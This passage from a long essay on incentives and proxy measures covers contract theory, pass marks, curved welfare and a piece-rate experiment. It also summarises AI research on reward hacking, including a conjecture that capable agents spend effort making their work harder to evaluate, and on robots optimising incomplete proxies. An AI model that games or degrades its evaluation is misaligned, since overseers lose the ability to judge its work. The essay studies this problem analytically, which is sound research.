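Contract theorists met the same problem when they tried to find the best contract among all possible ones. The agent will pick whatever action suits her best, so the principal has to compare the intended action with every alternative. The *first-order approach* replaces all those comparisons with one requirement, that the agent's payoff has zero slope at the intended action. Georgiadis notes that, for a differentiable payoff, this replacement is valid only if the payoff has a single peak. The linear-quadratic payoff βmᵀa − ½aᵀCa always has a single peak when C is positive definite, because it is then shaped like an upside-down bowl. The approach can fail when the cost, the signal or the reward has a less convenient shape.

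James Mirrlees pointed this out in a paper that circulated in 1975 and appeared in print only in 1999. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, reproduce his counterexample. The principal chooses a number x and the agent then chooses y to maximise

x·e^(−(y+1)²) + e^(−(y−1)²).

This payoff has two hills, one near y = −1 with a height of about x and one near y = 1 with a height of about 1. The principal's loss is (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², so she wants x to be 2 and y to be 1. While x is below 1, the agent chooses y near 1, as the principal wants. Once x exceeds 1, the other hill is higher and the agent jumps to y near −1.

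A principal who checks only the slope will choose an x just under 2 and expect y to be about 0.9, for a loss of about 0.01. The slope is zero there, but the point is the top of the lower hill. The agent goes to the top of the higher one, so the loss is about 3.9. The best the principal can do is x = 1 with y = 0.957, for a loss of about 1. She would never choose that point using the first-order approach because, judging by slopes alone, she would expect to reduce her loss by raising x a little more.

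A point where the agent's payoff has zero slope may not even be a peak. *A general solution method for moral hazard problems* (Ke and Ryan, 2018) adapts an example from Mirrlees in which the agent's action costs her (a² − 1)², which is zero at both a = 1 and a = −1, and a contract z pays her −za. The principal receives za − 2a². The first-order approach gives z = 1.5 and a = 0.5, with a predicted payoff of 0.25 for the principal. But at a = 0.5 the agent's payoff is at a local minimum, so she would gain by moving in either direction. She would actually choose about −1.15, which leaves the principal with −4.4. The best contract is z = 0, which gives the principal −2.

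In both examples the best contract leaves the agent indifferent between two distant actions, as does a reward of 1 in the set-up cost example. A principal who optimises against an agent whose behaviour can jump may end up at the point where it jumps, where a small error in her estimates can greatly reduce her payoff.

Mirrlees's remedy was to add further constraints, each requiring that the agent doesn't prefer some other action where her payoff also has zero slope. Ke and Ryan call these *no-jump constraints*. But the principal has to know where these actions are for every contract she might offer, and there is no general procedure for listing them.

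### When the shortcut is safe

Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the approach "generally invalid" but gave two conditions that together make it valid.

The *monotone likelihood ratio* condition requires a better result to be stronger evidence of higher effort. For any two effort levels, the probability of a result under the higher one divided by its probability under the lower one must rise with the result. This makes the best contract pay more for better results. The condition excludes signals whose extreme values mostly reflect luck, such as a rating that occasionally spikes because of a software fault. It also excludes agents who can gamble, since a very good result may then be a sign of recklessness.

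*Convexity of the distribution function* requires diminishing returns to effort, meaning that each extra unit of effort reduces the chance of falling short of any given mark by less than the unit before. This holds when effort is the number of independent attempts an agent makes before submitting the best one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of reaching some mark, her chance of falling short is 80% after one attempt, 64% after two and 51% after three. Any pay schedule that rises with the result is a sum of bonuses for reaching successive marks. If each expected bonus has diminishing returns to effort, so does total expected pay, and subtracting a convex effort cost leaves a payoff with only one peak.

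Bell-shaped noise does not meet the second condition. Suppose an assistant's monthly rating varies around her true average with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the mark is 80. Raising her average from 70 to 75 increases her chance of reaching the mark by 14 percentage points, while raising it from 75 to 80 adds another 34. Returns to effort therefore rise before they fall, which is enough to create a second peak.

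The convexity condition is much harder to satisfy than the monotone likelihood ratio property. Most distributions have only the latter, according to *Can CDFC and MLRP Conditions Be Both Satisfied for a Given Distribution?*. The literature had only one nontrivial example of a distribution satisfying both until LiCalzi and Spaeter added two families in *Distributions for the first-order approach to principal-agent problems*. In *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, Jewitt (1988) found the convexity condition too restrictive even for the basic model, and noted that Rogerson's two conditions don't work together if the principal observes more than one signal. Jewitt weakened the condition on the distribution but required the agent's utility from pay to rise with the result at a diminishing rate, as Kirkegaard (2017) explains in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility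 in moral hazard problems*. This requirement excludes stock options and bonuses for passing a threshold.

Nearly all of this work concerns a single activity. Kirkegaard extends it to several activities, provided that each produces its own independent signals. This extension doesn't cover the support company's rating, which mixes diagnosis and rapport.

The first-order approach can fail even when the cost of effort is exactly quadratic. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) gives an example in which a manager's output varies around her effort with a standard deviation of $20,000, and the owner cannot pay her less than zero. If her best outside option is a guaranteed $0, the best contract pays nothing for output below $113,100 and increasing amounts above it. Under this contract, she is indifferent between working at a level worth $177,200 and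 doing almost nothing.

The approach starts to work once the agent's outside option is worth more than about $600. To keep her, the owner has to improve the contract, and this raises her payoff from working by more than her payoff from giving up. Azevedo and Wolff prove that, under certain conditions, the approach is always valid if the outside option is good enough. The main condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property, and with fat-tailed noise they find examples where the approach fails even for agents with good alternatives. So jumps are mainly a danger when the owner can keep the agent on poor terms. The theorem only covers contracts chosen to maximise the owner's profit, not bonus schemes that someone picked because they looked sensible.

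Jumps also affect which measurements are useful. Holmström's 1979 condition for when an extra signal is valuable relied on the first-order approach. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces it with a condition that allows for large deviations. In the set-up cost example, checking for newly created accounts would be more useful than estimating more accurately how hard the agent works.

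### A pass mark with quadratic costs

A pass mark, like the $300 bonus for a monthly average above 80, rewards extra effort a great deal near the mark and almost not at all far below or above it. The marginal benefit of effort therefore rises and then falls, while under quadratic costs the marginal cost rises in a straight line. The two can cross more than once, giving the agent's net payoff one peak at low effort and another at high effort.

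Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, use this to explain why a more accurate test can select worse candidates. For example, suppose passing is worth 12 to each of two candidates, the pass mark is 4, and the score equals effort plus normally distributed noise. Effort e costs the qualified candidate 0.45e² and the unqualified one 0.55e², and it produces nothing of value.

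| Standard deviation of noise | Mark | Qualified candidate | Unqualified candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Tries, 90% chance of passing | Gives up |
| 0.25 | 4 | Tries, 96% chance | Tries, 95% chance |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | Tries, 96% chance | Gives up |

With the noisy test, the unqualified candidate would lose about 1 by trying, because trying takes a lot of effort and she might still fail. Halving the noise makes that effort more likely to succeed, so she now gains 0.7 by trying. Her effort jumps from almost none to 4.4 units, and the test hardly distinguishes between the two candidates.

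Raising the mark to 4.5 restores the difference, but the principal may not be able to stick to it. If only qualified people try, then someone who scores 4.4 is almost certainly qualified and unlucky, and the principal will want to let her through. Candidates expect this. In Si and Zhou's model, the principal waits until she has seen the scores and then sets the mark that is best for her, which is too low to keep unqualified candidates out. They prove that her payoff rises with precision at first but falls once precision is high enough. If she can commit to a mark in advance, more precision always helps. Frankel and Kartik's designer needed commitment for a similar reason.

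In their numerical example, candidates' abilities are spread evenly from 5 to 15, and the principal wants to approve only those above 11. As the noise vanishes, everyone above about 7.8 makes the effort and passes, so about 45% of the people she approves are unqualified. When precision is already high, increasing it does more harm than good. Almost everyone who makes the effort already passes and almost everyone else fails, so more precision barely improves the results for existing candidates. But it still draws in new, unqualified candidates, each of whom goes from nearly certain failure to nearly certain success.

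The proof assumes linear effort costs. Si and Zhou simulate quadratic costs and find that candidates again switch between low and high effort, and that the principal's payoff again falls at high precision. The result also depends on the effort being wasteful. If an exam made weak candidates learn something useful, drawing them in would do some good.

They also give a case with quadratic costs and a reward that is linear in the candidate's estimated ability. More precision also makes everyone try harder in this case, but nobody's behaviour jumps, and the signal becomes more informative. So stronger incentives to impress the principal cause the problem only if they also make some candidates' behaviour jump.

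### When an activity falls to zero

A milder abrupt change can also occur when an activity reaches a limit. The quadratic model lets the entries of *a* fall indefinitely, but an agent can't spend less than zero time on anything. At this limit, called a *corner solution*, the first-order condition becomes an inequality because the agent would do even less of the activity if she could.

The teacher whose tests cover only basic skills has a cost matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Each unit of reward leads her to add two thirds of an hour of test preparation and cut a third of an hour of higher-order thinking. If she originally spent two hours a week on higher-order thinking, none is left at β = 6. At β = 9 the formula predicts a cut of three hours, one more than she had. Thinking time actually stays at zero once β passes 6, and each further unit of reward adds only half an hour of preparation,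 because she can no longer make preparation easier by cutting thinking time.

At β = 6 the slope of her behaviour jumps, though the behaviour itself doesn't, and this can mislead a school that re-measures as it goes. Suppose an hour of thinking is worth 3 and an hour of preparation 1. Up to β = 6, each unit of reward lowers gross welfare by a third. Beyond it, each unit raises welfare by a half, because her thinking time has already fallen to zero. A school that tests a small increase at β = 8 will find that it raises welfare, although welfare is still 1 below its level with no bonus.

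Corners also appear in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang. Their AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real objective, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated quality than the principal would like. Whether it abandons the quality depends on the value of the first unit of effort. If that value is unlimited (economists call this the Inada condition), every quality gets some effort.

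If the marginal return to effort on a quality is finite at zero effort, the agent may stop working on that quality entirely. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only one and rewards it at its true value. Effort e yields ln(1 + e) of either quality, and the agent has 4 units of effort to divide between them. The principal would like 2 units spent on each. At λ = 0.5 the agent spends 1 unit on the unevaluated quality, and at λ = 0.8 it spends none. Raising λ further makes the agent more responsive to the evaluation but doesn't change how it divides its effort, so an experimenter who varied λ only between 0.8 and 1 would conclude that λ doesn't matter.

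### Do more capable agents turn on the evaluation?

In those results the agent takes the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that this stops being true when the agent's capability, measured by its budget B, exceeds a threshold B*. Below B*, the agent spends its whole budget on its output and favours the qualities that count towards the evaluation. Above B*, it spends part of its budget on making the evaluation worse, by producing work that is harder to assess. Wang and Huang name the two regimes after Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell, who each described how measures become less reliable when people use them as targets.

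They say plainly that they have not proved this. The argument they offer runs as follows.

1. The evaluation covers no more of an agent's output, and possibly less, as the agent becomes more capable, because its output becomes more complex. They regard this assumption as plausible but not undeniable.
2. The agent can also reduce the coverage deliberately, at the expense of effort on its output.
3. When B is small, the first units of productive effort are so valuable (the Inada condition again) that degrading the evaluation can't compete.
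4. When B is large, diminishing returns have lowered the value of further productive effort, while the payoff from degrading the evaluation has grown with B. Somewhere in between, the two are equal.

The missing step is to show that the two curves cross only once. If they cross several times, an agent could start to degrade its evaluation at one level of capability and stop at a higher one.

A more basic gap in the fourth step is that the paper assumes the agent benefits from degrading the evaluation, instead of deriving that benefit. Under the paper's objective, the agent earns extra reward for qualities that the evaluation covers, so reducing coverage would lose it reward and use up budget, and the benefit has to come from somewhere else.

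Even a complete proof would not show that the agent's behaviour jumps at B*, because the best amount of degradation could rise gradually from zero there, as diversion does for Pinter's agent once the proxy score matters enough. Wang and Huang's second conjecture, that the principal's welfare may fall as capability grows past B*, depends on the transition being sharp. Their method for predicting distortions would not give advance warning of a jump either. When the principal's objective or the reward is nonlinear, the method uses slopes at the agent's current behaviour, and they claim their results only near that point.

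In the set-up cost example, greater capability can make an agent's behaviour jump. The reward threshold for manipulation, √(2kF), falls when manipulation becomes easier to start or to continue. The original agent has a threshold of 1, so it does no manipulation at a reward of 0.8. If a more capable agent faces half the set-up cost and half the running cost, with the cost of real work unchanged, its threshold is 0.5. At the same reward, it does 6.4 units of manipulation, and gross welfare falls from 0.8 to −5.6.

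## When does a reward that helps near the baseline do harm further away?

A reward that helps when it is small can do harm when it is large, even if the agent responds exactly as a* = βC⁻¹m predicts, with no jumps or corners. In that case, the harm comes from the curvature of welfare, which a linear approximation of welfare leaves out.

### Twice the peak

To include that curvature, keep the response linear and write the change in welfare as:

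ΔW = gᵀa − ½aᵀHa.

The matrix H records how quickly each activity loses value as the agent does more of it. If u stands for C⁻¹m, the agent's response per unit of reward, then a = βu and

ΔW = β·gᵀu − ½β²·uᵀHu.

Suppose that gᵀu and uᵀHu are both positive. Like net surplus, the welfare gain then rises and later falls as β grows. Setting its slope to zero gives the reward at which it peaks:

β_peak = gᵀu / (uᵀHu).

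The welfare gain is zero at β = 0 and, because a parabola is symmetric around its peak, zero again at 2β_peak. Doubling the reward from β_peak therefore eliminates the gain, and any larger reward leaves the principal worse off than no reward.

For example, suppose there is one activity, with C = g = m = 1 and H = 0.5. The agent chooses a = β, so welfare changes by β − ¼β².

| β | Gain in signal | Linearised welfare gain | True welfare gain |
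|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | −3 |

The agent isn't manipulating anything here, and at the baseline the signal measures exactly what the principal values. She simply gets too much of it. (When the cost alone caused a reversal, welfare was linear and the mix of work and manipulation got worse.)

The reversal can also happen when the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the principal sets the reward at β = 2, where the welfare gain peaks, and leaves it there. If the agent's cost c then falls from 1 to 0.5, the agent moves 4 units instead of 2, and the welfare gain falls from 1 to 0.

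If the agent's effort counts too, the best rate becomes gᵀu / (mᵀu + uᵀHu + rσ²), which is the earlier formula with uᵀHu added to the denominator. For the assistant who adjusts only diagnosis, the earlier formula gave a best rate of 20 cents a point. Suppose the value of a minute starts at 20 cents and falls by 2 cents with each minute she adds. At 20 cents a point she adds ten minutes, which are worth 100 cents to the company and cost her 100 cents of effort, so the net surplus is zero. The best rate is now 10 cents a point, with a surplus of 50 cents.

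### A good that nobody measures

Curved welfare can also cause a reversal when the agent takes time away from something the signal doesn't measure. Suppose an agent divides 2 units of time between a measured good x₁ and an unmeasured good x₂, and welfare is √x₁ + √x₂. At the baseline, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.5. Her effort cost of changing x₁ is ½(x₁ − 0.5)², so a reward of β per unit of x₁ moves her to x₁ = 0.5 + β, up to the limit of 2.

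| β | x₁ | x₂ | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.82 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

A small reward corrects an imbalance, because the agent was neglecting x₁. Past β = 0.5 the reward creates the opposite imbalance, and past β = 1 welfare is below its starting level. The reward can raise welfare by at most 0.07 and lower it by as much as 0.52.

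This curve is symmetric around x₁ = 1, so welfare returns to its starting level at exactly twice the peak reward even though the curve isn't quadratic. A principal who measured its slope and curvature at the baseline would predict a peak at β = 0.35 and no gain left at 0.71, but the true values are 0.5 and 1. Her estimates are too low, which is the safer direction, because the curvature shrinks between the baseline and the peak. If the curvature grew instead, she would predict the peak at too large a reward.

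### How an omitted attribute can cause unlimited loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalised this example in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but gives a robot a proxy objective that mentions only some of them. Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot gradually changes the world in any way that raises the proxy, until the proxy can go no higher. It has no effort cost, so the length of time it runs plays the role that β plays for a quadratic agent.

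The paper's first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Without the resource constraint, the robot could raise the attributes in the proxy and leave the rest alone.

Reaching the floor is not always a disaster, and they give a condition for when it is. For every level of utility, however low, the set of states that the resource constraint allows and that are at least that good, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded (*compact*). Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, a low enough floor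 on an omitted attribute guarantees that utility ends up no higher than that level.

The square-root example doesn't have this property, since welfare can never fall below 1.41. If welfare were ln x₁ + ln x₂ instead, it would start at −0.29. It would end at −3.9 with a floor of 0.01 on x₂ and at −8.5 with a floor of 0.0001, and would fall without limit as the floor approached zero.

To make the condition easier to check, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from spending a little more of the resource on it. Unlimited loss is possible if three conditions hold. First, each attribute affects utility and resource use separately. Second, as an attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and approaches zero. Third, the resource needed for another unit of any attribute never falls below some positive minimum.

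They illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of their levels can add up to at most 100. When the proxy covers revenue and engagement, utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Every other pair of attributes also eventually leads to a loss. As an example with invented numbers, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The total rises to 20 if all four move to 5, but falls to 14.1 if revenue and engagement rise to about 7.07 each and the other two drop to 0.

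*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a similar model and finds a condition under which a proxy can be catastrophic even if it depends on every attribute.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. First, the floors on the attributes in a real case may be high enough to prevent any harm. In his example, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy is x. The optimiser ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so utility is about 4.25. That is a loss if it started at (3, 3), where utility was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where utility was 4. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can do harm even when utility has such a limit.

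Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy for long enough must then leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. The square-root example satisfies this condition, since welfare starts at 1.93 and can't exceed 1.41 once x₂ is zero. If x₂ couldn't fall below 0.6, welfare would end at 1.96 and the condition would fail. Neth's condition seems the more useful of the two for a principal with a particular baseline, but she still has to judge how bad it would be to lose something she isn't measuring.

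### Holding the rest still, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is also a gain in utility. But in the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for raising revenue and engagement, so the robot leaves utility unchanged. They also concede that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

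The other remedy is for the human to revise the proxy as the world changes. This fails against a robot that might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The human can then reward the most sensitive attributes and update the list before the robot has moved too far. Improvement is guaranteed until some omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as those in the proxy. If the recommender takes all its resources from diversity, it reaches that point when revenue, engagement and diversity are each at 4.1 and well-being is still at 7, for a total of 19.4.

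Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if utility has diminishing returns and the constraint is suitably convex. The human always rewards the most and least sensitive attributes together and holds the others fixed. The recommender would first trade diversity for revenue until both reached 5, then trade well-being for engagement until both of those reached 5, and the total would be 20.

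Neth objects that changing the proxy this way requires the human to be able to measure every attribute at some point. People usually settle for a proxy because they can't.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers limiting the robot's capability instead. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. For a sufficiently limited agent, some proxy improves on the present state even if it contains little information. The paper doesn't give a method for finding that proxy.

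### A reversal with nothing curved

In these examples, either welfare or the resource constraint is curved. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a reversal can occur even when neither is curved. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, by rewarding what it does. For each policy, we can record how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later visits less than earlier ones. The policy's expected reward is exactly the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. This holds for both the proxy and the true reward, so H is zero and linearised welfare is correct at any distance.

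However, only some combinations of visit frequencies are achievable. They form a solid shape with flat sides, whose corners are policies with no randomness. Inside the shape, an optimiser moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward.

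The quadratic model can show the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of work raises the signal by 2 and welfare by 1, a unit of manipulation raises the signal by 1 and lowers welfare by 1, and C is the identity matrix. There is only one unit of work to do. The agent does 2β units of work and β units of manipulation, so welfare rises by β, until the work runs out at β = 0.5. After that, a higher reward adds only manipulation, and the welfare gain is 1 − β. It is back to zero at β = 1 and reaches −1 at β = 2. (For the teacher who ran out of time to cut from higher-order thinking, reaching a limit had the opposite effect and made further increases in the reward helpful.)

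Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can start to fall at a side only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that side. In the example, these angles are 72 and 27 degrees. If the second activity raised welfare by 1 instead of lowering it, the first angle would be 18 degrees, and welfare would keep rising after the work ran out. They also prove that each turn takes the optimiser further from the direction of the proxy, so the risk that the true reward falls grows as optimisation continues.

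To find out how common reversals are, researchers generated small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then found the policy each proxy favours at different strengths of optimisation. The true reward rose and then fell as optimisation strengthened in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In a separate set of runs, proxies at a larger angle to the true reward produced larger drops, but the angle explained only 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. The number of situations in the world had no detectable effect.

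The 19.3% figure shows that reversals don't require an unusual environment, but it is a poor guide to how often designed rewards will go wrong, because these rewards were random. Language models trained against learned reward models can show the same rise and fall.

### Stopping early, and what it costs

The principal can also use the geometry to decide when to stop optimising. Suppose she knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, but not in which direction. Every reward function she considers possible increases as long as the optimiser moves at an angle of less than 90° − θ to the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues therefore track how much the proxy rises per unit of distance moved, and stop as soon as this rate falls below sin θ times its maximum.

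With a bound of 10 degrees on θ, the optimiser can continue until the rate falls to 17% of the maximum, but with a bound of 60 degrees it has to stop at 87%. In the work and manipulation example, the rate is down to 45% of the maximum when the work runs out. A principal who knows only that θ is at most 72 degrees would correctly stop there, while one with a bound of 18 degrees would continue.

The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost about 10% of the true reward on average in the random worlds, 20% in the trees, 30% in plain grids and 44% in grids with a cliff edge. It stops when *any* possible true reward would fall, even if most would keep rising. A line fitted to the cases with a drop suggests that stopping early raised the true reward, on average, only if the drop would have exceeded about a fifth of the difference between the worst and best policies. A principal might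 accept the loss if a reversal would be a disaster.

The rule also depends on the accuracy of the bound. If θ is too large, the optimiser stops sooner than it needs to, and if θ is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

Readers raised a related problem in the comments on a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. John Wentworth argued that a proxy does little harm if it is close to the true objective everywhere, since maximising a proxy that is never off by more than ε loses at most 2ε, and that harmful proxies stop working altogether in some region. His example was a bounty on dead snakes, which tracked the number of snakes destroyed until people began to farm them. One reply suggested that the paper's angle, θ, can account for this because it gives roughly equal weight to all situations and actions, including those nobody has encountered.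 Measured this way, the bounty was never close to the true objective. But this makes θ hard to estimate, because a principal who has watched only ordinary behaviour can find a close match between proxy and true reward and still have no bound on θ.

### When no reversal occurs

An imperfect signal doesn't have to lead to a reversal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found four possible patterns as optimisation increases. The quadratic model with curved welfare produces the same four, depending on the signs of gᵀu and uᵀHu.

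| gᵀu | uᵀHu | Welfare as β rises |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Rises, then falls |
| Positive | Zero or negative | Always rises |
| Negative | Zero or positive | Always falls |
| Negative | Negative | Falls, then rises |

If the agent never meets a limit, welfare keeps rising with the reward when gᵀC⁻¹m is positive and welfare has no diminishing returns in the direction of the agent's response. Diminishing returns in other directions don't cause a reversal. For example, let g = (1, 1), m = (1, 0) and C be the identity matrix, and let only the second activity have diminishing returns, with H₂₂ = 1. The agent changes only the first activity, so welfare keeps rising. If C₁₂ is 0.5 instead, each unit of reward also reduces the second activity by two thirds of a unit. Welfare then peaks at β = 1.5 and returns to its baseline level at β = 3.

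If H is positive in the direction of the response, the principal can still avoid a reversal by keeping β below β_peak. A limit on the agent may also prevent a reversal. In the square-root example, a floor of 1 on x₂ would stop the agent exactly at the peak.

Limits can also cause reversals, as they did in the work and manipulation example. To rule this out, the principal has to check the agent's direction of movement along each limit it reaches. Welfare keeps rising as long as

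(g − Ha)ᵀ(da/dβ) > 0,

where g − Ha is the value of a little more of each activity at the agent's current position and da/dβ is the direction in which a higher reward moves it. Neth gives a case that passes this test even though the proxy omits something valuable. Utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Once the resources run out, each further unit of y costs a unit of x, but y is worth twice as much and its value never falls. Maximising the proxy therefore maximises utility too, wherever the floors are.

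There is one guarantee that needs no information about C or the limits. It requires welfare to be higher whenever the signal is higher, across everything the agent could do. To see why this is enough, let s(a) be the signal without noise and K(a) the agent's cost. Suppose she chooses a at reward β and a′ at a higher reward β′. Since each choice is at least as good for her as the other at its own reward,

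βs(a) − K(a) ≥ βs(a′) − K(a′), and

β′s(a′) − K(a′) ≥ β′s(a) − K(a).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the costs gives (β′ − β)(s(a′) − s(a)) ≥ 0. A higher reward therefore never lowers the signal, so it never lowers welfare, even if her behaviour jumps. *Optimizing the Score* points out that a signal that overstates welfare by the same amount everywhere meets this requirement. If H is zero, any linear signal whose gradient m is a positive multiple of g also meets it. Otherwise, matching m to g at the baseline is not enough. In the first example where welfare peaked at β = 2, m and g were identical, but the signal kept rising after welfare began to fall.

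## Does the quadratic model fit how people respond to incentives?

Under the quadratic model, the response rises in a straight line with the reward, and the mix of real and false improvement stays the same as the reward grows. An experiment can test both predictions. Testing for a straight line requires at least three levels of pay, counting zero as one. Testing whether the mix changes also requires a way to tell real improvement from false.

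### Ten minutes of button pressing

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Each person had ten minutes to alternately press the "a" and "b" keys as fast as possible, and scored a point for each pair. Everyone received $1 for taking part. The researchers randomly assigned people to 18 groups of about 550, five of which differed only in the bonus per point. The last two columns of the table show the quadratic model's predictions, which extend a straight line from the result with no bonus through the result at one of the low rates.

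| Bonus per 100 points | Average score | Line through 0 and 0.1 cents | Line through 0 and 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,521 | 1,521 | 1,521 |
| 0.1 cents | 1,883 | 1,883 | 1,572 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 | 5,141 | 2,029 |
| 4 cents | 2,132 | 16,001 | 3,553 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 | 37,721 | 6,601 |

The straight line fits badly. A company that tried the smallest bonus first would gain 362 points and, by scaling that gain in proportion to the bonus, would expect a score of about 37,700 at 10 cents, or 63 points a second. DellaVigna and Pope thought scores above 3,500 were physically impossible. If the company ran its pilot at 1 cent instead, it would predict better, but it would still expect three times the actual score at 10 cents and would underestimate the response to the smallest bonus. The average score rises by 3,620 points per cent of bonus between the two lowest rates, but by only 7 between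 the two highest.

Differences between people can't explain the curve on their own. If each person had a different quadratic cost, each person's effort would rise in a straight line with the reward, and so would the average. Limits on speed could explain some of the curve, since a person who has reached her top speed can't respond to more money. Without a bonus, 20% of people scored below 1,000 points, but less than 8% did with any of the piece rates, so some of the large first increase came from people who had barely been trying.

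### How steep the cost must be

To explain why people press buttons for no bonus, DellaVigna and Pope assumed that each point gives them a small non-monetary reward. They then fitted two cost functions to the scores at 0, 1 and 10 cents. In the first, marginal cost is proportional to effort raised to some power, and a power of 1 would give the quadratic model. The estimated power is 33, with a standard error of 10, which puts it more than three standard errors above 1. At a power of 33, going 2% faster roughly doubles the marginal cost of a point.

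The second function is exponential. Its marginal cost doubles with every 44 extra points, so multiplying the bonus by ten always adds about 146 points.

Each function has three unknowns, so either can fit three averages perfectly, and such a fit isn't evidence for either. The researchers left two rates out of the fit, and these provide a useful test. At 4 cents both functions predict about 2,116 points, and the true average was 2,132. At 0.1 cents the power function predicts 1,893 and the exponential predicts 1,883, which exactly matches the true average. The straight line that best fits the same three rates misses by about 210 points at 4 cents and 140 at 0.1 cents. Both omitted rates lie between rates used in the fit, so the test provides little evidence about bonuses above 10 cents.

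Both fitted functions are smooth, so the Taylor argument still holds and a small enough bonus produces a proportional response, but that bonus would have to be tiny. For the exponential function, the earlier error formula gives a 10% error at about 0.00007 cents per 100 points, which would pay a person who scored 2,000 about a thousandth of a cent. The lowest rate in the experiment was roughly 1,500 times larger. The 0.00007-cent limit depends on the estimate of unpaid motivation, whose standard error is larger than the estimate, and nobody tested a bonus that small. Even so, the quadratic formula is useless at every rate an employer might offer for this task.

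The shape of the cost function also affects the agent's surplus. If the cost is quadratic, effort costs the agent half of what she earns from the extra work. At 10 cents per 100 points, people scored 654 more points than with no bonus and earned about 65 cents for them, so a quadratic cost implies that the extra effort cost them about 33 cents. Under both fitted functions, it cost them about 6 cents. A principal who assumed a quadratic cost would therefore overstate the burden on her workers by a factor of about five. These costs were inferred rather than observed, on the assumption that each person stopped when one more point was no longer worth the effort.

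The result is solid for this task. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the standard errors of the averages are only about 30 points. It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary jobs. Ten minutes is too short for much fatigue, and average speed stayed roughly constant throughout. Among the piece rates, only the 0.1-cent bonus had a weaker effect in the last few minutes. Over months, an assistant who decides how long to spend on each ticket may have a much flatter cost curve than someone who is already pressing keys nearly as fast as she can.

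The experiment doesn't test whether the mix stays constant, because it rewards a single activity and the researchers tried to exclude cheating. They dropped 48 people who scored above 4,000 points and had probably used a program to press the keys. Counting such people at each piece rate would be a crude test of whether the mix changes.

If honest effort followed this curve and manipulation had a quadratic cost, the false share of the gain would rise sharply with the bonus. For example, if a 1-cent bonus produced the 508 honest points in the data plus a hypothetical 56 false ones, 10% of the gain would be false. At 10 cents, the honest gain would be 654 points, but manipulation would grow tenfold to 560 points, and the false share would be 46%.

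### A scoring rule built on quadratic costs

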